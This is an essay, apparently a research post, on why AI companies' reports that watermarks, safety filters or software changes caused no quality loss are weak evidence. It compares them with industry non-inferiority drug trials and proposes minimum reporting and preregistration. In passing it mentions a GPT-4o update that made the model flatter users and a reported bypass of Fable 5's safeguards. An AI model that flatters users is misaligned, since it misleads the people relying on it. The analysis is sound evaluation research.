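| Program versions, web search and two months of prompt changes | No loss of quality | No sample sizes published |

OpenAI trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. The results gave some evidence of a problem with older machines. This association could be due to chance or to differences between users, but evaluations run on each type of hardware also suggested a problem with the older machines.

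OpenAI attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in behaviour, not to a single large fault. If the language bug affected 0.25% of sessions, the upper limit, someone with ten sessions a day would have had about a 53% chance of meeting it within a month. Users had also begun connecting more external tools to Codex, while OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler set-ups, so some users may have got worse results from unchanged software.

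The findings of "no loss" are hard to assess without sample sizes. The investigation also missed a fault. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the fault entered the command-line program in version 0.43, released on 1 October 2025. Programs that Codex started received different environment variables (settings that a user's system passes to software) and could silently fall back to other ways of working. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI fixed it the next day.

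OpenAI had evaluated every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one. But Fitch explains that the fault produced no obvious error message and appeared only in certain environments. A test machine set up differently would have given normal results.

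## Why companies report that they found no effect

When OpenAI investigated Codex, it cleared several suspected causes without publishing how many tasks it had tested. Google and Anthropic reported that watermarking did no harm, also without the figures a reader would need to work out how small a loss they could have detected. The argument for distrusting such reports has three premises:

1. A company that has to make a change, or wants to, gains from reporting that the change did no harm.
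2. A weak test will probably find no harm even if there is some.
3. The company chooses the test, the measure and what to publish.

If all three hold, a company's report of no effect is weaker evidence than it looks. This can happen when staff can choose among several defensible tests and tend to publish the ones with favorable results, even if nobody lies.

Suppose an intervention has a 50% chance of causing a loss of a certain size, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows the probability that the intervention caused the loss, given that the company reported "no significant difference".

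| What the company did | Chance that the loss is real |
|---|---|
| Ran one test with 80% power | 17% |
| Ran five independent tests with 80% power and published one that found nothing | 40% |
| Ran one test with 6% power | 50% |

A reader who sees only the words "no significant difference" cannot tell which row applies.

### Whether the premises hold

Whether the first premise holds depends on the intervention. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text to comply with EU law, so it could not simply drop the watermark in Europe if it measured a loss. Reporting the loss would upset customers without helping them. But other major developers signed the same code of practice, so customers who left would probably find a watermark elsewhere. A company that wanted the law relaxed would also gain from publishing a loss.

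Companies readily admit that safety filters get in the way of harmless work. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new filter in response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Acknowledging this may have helped the company, since the government was worried about too little blocking. The paper reports that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it gives no figure for the increase in flagged harmless requests.

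A company would gain little by denying that its filter blocks harmless requests, because users can see when that happens. Harm that users cannot see is easier to deny. In a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that the hidden safeguards Fable 5 had at launch could be narrower than visible ones and so have "very few false positives", which no user could have checked.

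The second premise follows from the arithmetic in the first section, but a test can also be weak because of its format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for its model o3, the safety report published with the model. On a test of practical virology, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. OpenAI had used questions with a single right option. When SecureBio, which developed the test, asked the models to pick out every right option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A company has reason to welcome evidence that its new model knows no more about viruses than the last one. But SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published the card, so the example does not suggest that OpenAI chose an easy test on purpose.

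The third premise is only partly true. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For each of 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, but that party was usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for about 15% of combinations on agent tasks and under 1% on safety benchmarks. Anyone can run a released model on a public benchmark, but testing an intervention requires the model both with and without it, and usually only the company has both versions.

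Developers also explain less than outsiders about how they tested. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings such as the temperature. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them and developers none. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences will be due to chance or to different set-ups, which is hard to check without the settings.

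### Drug trials that ask whether a treatment is no worse

Medical researchers have measured for decades how often a study's results favour its funder. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, cites a review of 75 such comparisons, in which industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51).

The closest parallel to a company's claim of no harm is the non-inferiority trial. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli et al., 2015) examined 319 trials from 2011 that compared treatments directly and had at least 100 participants, of which 85 were non-inferiority or equivalence trials. *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* (Soonawala, Dekkers et al., 2016) replied with a separate collection of 175 comparisons published between 1993 and 2009.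 *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* (Gyawali, Tessema et al., 2019) examined 23 trials of cancer drugs that measured how long patients lived.

| Collection | Successful, industry-funded | Successful, other funding |
|---|---|---|
| Flacco and colleagues | 55 of 57 (96%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| Soonawala and colleagues | 145 of 175 (83%) for all funders together | No important difference by funder |
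| Gyawali and colleagues | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

The gap in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the other two collections do not confirm it. The cancer trials are weak evidence either way, because a comparison of only 23 trials would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one Flacco and colleagues found. The 175 comparisons are stronger evidence against such a gap, although they cover earlier years.

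In all three collections, most non-inferiority trials succeed, whoever funds them. Soonawala and colleagues call the design very "safe" from a company's point of view. An AI company that uses a non-inferiority test no longer benefits from a small sample, but it still has other choices to make.

### Why so many of these trials succeed

In the cancer trials, industry-funded trials had margins about as generous as the others, which counts against the explanation that companies find no effect because they choose generous margins. Of the 20 margins expressed as a hazard ratio, 14 allowed a rise of 20% or more in the rate of death. Calculated from the figures that Gyawali and colleagues list, the average margin was a 24% rise in the nine industry-funded trials and 23% in the other eleven. The strictest margin, 8%, was in an industry-funded trial.

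Poorly justified margins are common in public research too. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification for the margin in only 62 of 114 trials. Readers also often cannot check when researchers chose a margin. In *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025) found that the original registration included the margin for 3.0% of trials completed between 2010 and 2015, and for 9.2% of those first posted in 2022 and 2023.

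Sponsors also choose what to compare. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that results of trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, tended to favour the sponsor's own drug even when companies had paid for all the trials. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, on a class of diabetes drugs, found less favourable results when a competitor was the sponsor. If this is bias, it follows the sponsor's interest and can make a drug look worse as well as better. Rival companies seldom pay jointly for a trial comparing their drugs, and did so in only three of the 182 industry-funded trials in the 2011 sample.

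In the cancer trials, the choice of design also differed by funder. Gyawali and colleagues considered a non-inferiority design justified if the new treatment was cheaper, easier to take or better for quality of life, since patients might then accept a slightly less effective drug. In nine trials, the new treatment offered none of these benefits. Industry alone funded eight of them and helped fund the ninth.

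Companies may also leave failed trials unpublished. For this alone to explain the gap in the 2011 sample, they would have had to withhold about 20 failures. Including those would give them 55 successes in 77 trials, the same 71% as the other funders had. That is a lot of missing trials, but Flacco and colleagues had no data on unpublished trials and could not rule this out.

The innocent explanation is that sponsors have already run several smaller trials by the time they pay for a large one, so they know their drugs well. This must be part of the answer, but it doesn't easily account for 55 successes out of 57. Even if every new drug were exactly as good as the old one, trials with 90% power would succeed about 51 times in 57, and would reach 55 or more only 7% of the time. Some of the new drugs may have been slightly better than the old ones, or the trials may have been unusually large.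 Flacco and colleagues also counted a trial as favourable if it succeeded on any one of its main outcomes, which raises the rate for all funders.

There is good evidence that most of the successes were genuine, at least in cancer. When Gyawali and colleagues pooled their 23 trials, the rate of death on the new treatments was 0.97 times the rate on the old ones, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.02. Poor reporting also does not seem to help a trial succeed. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 trials in major medical journals, found that 62% of the most poorly reported trials concluded non-inferiority, compared with 82% of the rest, though the trend was on the edge of statistical significance.

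### Where the parallel breaks down

Drug companies work under much closer supervision than AI companies. Sponsors had registered 86% of the industry-funded trials in the 2011 sample, and regulators examine the results before a drug goes on sale. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, also calls for a description of the funder's role in the design, analysis and reporting. AI companies have no comparable duties when they report that a watermark or a new system prompt did no harm. Most of their tests are not non-inferiority tests, so a small sample still makes them more likely to find no significant effect.

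On the other hand, a drug company often needs a successful trial before it can sell anything, whereas Google did not need approval to watermark Gemini. An AI company can also have better reasons to expect no harm than any early drug trial provides. The proof that SynthID-Text preserves the average is one example, within the limits of what it proves.

Many AI evaluations cost only a few dollars, so a company can easily run 20 and publish the best. The low cost also makes it easy for outsiders to check the result if they have access to both versions of the model. By contrast, few outsiders can afford to repeat a late-stage industry clinical trial, for which the SPIRIT guideline cites an estimated median cost of $21.4 million.

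### Reasons to believe a company

A company that makes its product worse loses customers, so it has good reason to measure quality carefully in private and drop harmful changes. If it does, most of the changes it announces will be sound. Suppose 30 of 100 proposed interventions are harmful and the company drops every one that fails an internal test. If the test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, only 8% of the interventions it keeps will be harmful. With 10% power, 29% will be, which is almost the same as with no testing. An outsider does not know how much power the company's test had.

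This protection is weaker when the law requires the intervention, because the company can adjust the settings but cannot drop it. It is also weaker for small losses, which no single customer notices. A company therefore has strong commercial reasons to find a loss of 5 points and much weaker ones to look for a loss of 0.1 points.

Companies do publish their own failures. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and the faults in Codex, and Anthropic explained the server bugs of 2025 and the Claude Code faults of 2026. These accounts contain details that no outsider could have found, some of them embarrassing. But all four followed complaints from users, so they are weak evidence of how often companies disclose a loss that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's research on filters is better evidence of candour, because Sharma and colleagues published their prototype's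 very high refusal rate even though no customer had ever used it.

### What published documents leave out

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under it, a company would report the number of test items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the results that would have changed its conclusion.

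Reed and colleagues scored three system cards from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available, against a set of criteria. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for its virology results, while the cards for o3 and Claude Opus 4 did not. None of the three stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusions. Although it gave intervals, Google's card met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting those it met only in part. Claude Opus 4's card met up to 11 of 23.

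Research papers often have similar gaps. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reviewed 27 papers that evaluate models built to choose from fixed options. Twelve gave neither a confidence interval nor a significance test for their main results. In at least seven, researchers made choices about the design, the measure or a threshold after the evaluation, and in one they added the headline measure afterwards. Commercial incentives are therefore probably not the only reason for weak reporting.

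### A minimum report

A reader can judge a report of no effect without having to trust the company's motives if it includes six things:

- the measure, and the kinds of harm it would miss;
- the number of outcomes counted, which for a thumbs-up button means ratings rather than responses;
- the confidence interval for the change;
- the margin, with evidence that the company fixed it beforehand;
- the groups examined separately, such as biologists or programmers;
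- who outside the company could repeat the test or reanalyse the data.

A company can report this in a few lines. It could write, for example, that the failure rate rose by 0.02 points in a test with 5 million graded answers per version, that the interval ran from −0.01 to +0.05, and that it had registered a margin of 0.1 points a month earlier. It should also list the other comparisons it ran, because readers can't tell from the six items whether it ran five tests and published only one.

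The next table applies the list to the main text of the published claims about watermarks and filters. The last row covers the independent test by Nemecek and colleagues.

| Claim and measure | Outcomes counted | Interval | Margin set in advance | Groups examined | Who could repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini watermark: thumbs ratings | About 20 million responses, number rated not given | Mentioned, not given | None stated | None | Google |
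| Gemma watermark: side-by-side choices | 3,000 pairs | Not given | None stated | None | Anyone can reanalyse the ratings |
| Claude watermark: content, creativity, readability | Not given | Not given | None stated | None | Anthropic |
| First Claude filter: 0.38 points more refusals | 5,000 conversations | Not given | None stated for real traffic | Chemistry questions | Anthropic |
| Later Claude filter: 0.05% of queries refused | Not given | Not given | None stated | Scientific requests, without figures | Anthropic |
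| Fable 5 biology filter: 85% fewer switches to a weaker model | Not given | Not given | None stated | None | Anthropic |
| SynthID-Text on open models: prose and code | 500 questions and 364 programming problems | Given | 5 points | Prose and code | Anyone |

Three of the six company claims come with a sample size, and one comes with data that outsiders can check. None gives a confidence interval or a margin for real use. Dathathri and colleagues write that the differences in Gemini's ratings were "well within the 95% confidence intervals", so Google had calculated the intervals and could easily have published them. Anthropic must have counted the biology requests behind its 85% figure, so it could have published that count too.

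A claim can still be true when items on the list are missing. The proof behind SynthID-Text supports the first two claims, and the third if Anthropic uses suitable settings. But Nemecek and colleagues supplied nearly everything on the list with far fewer resources than Google or Anthropic. Theirs is also the only test in the table that could have failed by its own stated standard, and it did fail on one of the two models.

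### Registering tests and letting outsiders run them

A company can show that it fixed a margin in advance by preregistering the test, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for making preregistration compulsory in AI research, while acknowledging that it can lengthen projects and add stress. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require it, and at least ask authors who did not preregister to explain why. Neither proposal would apply to claims that companies make in blog posts.

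Preregistration is still rare. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistered plan for any of 635 benchmarks, though their data field for such links is new and most of their data come from sources that do not collect them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that preregistration is feasible even when models change every few weeks. It registered its full protocol on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would count, then applied the protocol to six models released later. Only the first, Grok 4.20, was treated as the confirmatory test. A company that plans to add a watermark knows far more about its next model than these researchers knew about the models they would test.

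Most non-inferiority trials are listed in medical registries, but few entries include the margin, so a register for AI tests would need to make the margin a required field.

Companies may object that a full report would reveal secrets, such as a watermark's key or the prompts that a filter blocks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include the body's statement in its report. Anthropic already lets US government researchers test Fable 5's safeguards, which they agreed are very strong. It has also promised them earlier access to future models so that they can test capabilities and safeguards before release. The promise does not mention measuring how much the safeguards reduce quality for ordinary users, but the same arrangement would allow it. The testers would need to be able to switch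 the filter or watermark off, run both versions on the same requests, and publish the interval for the difference in quality.
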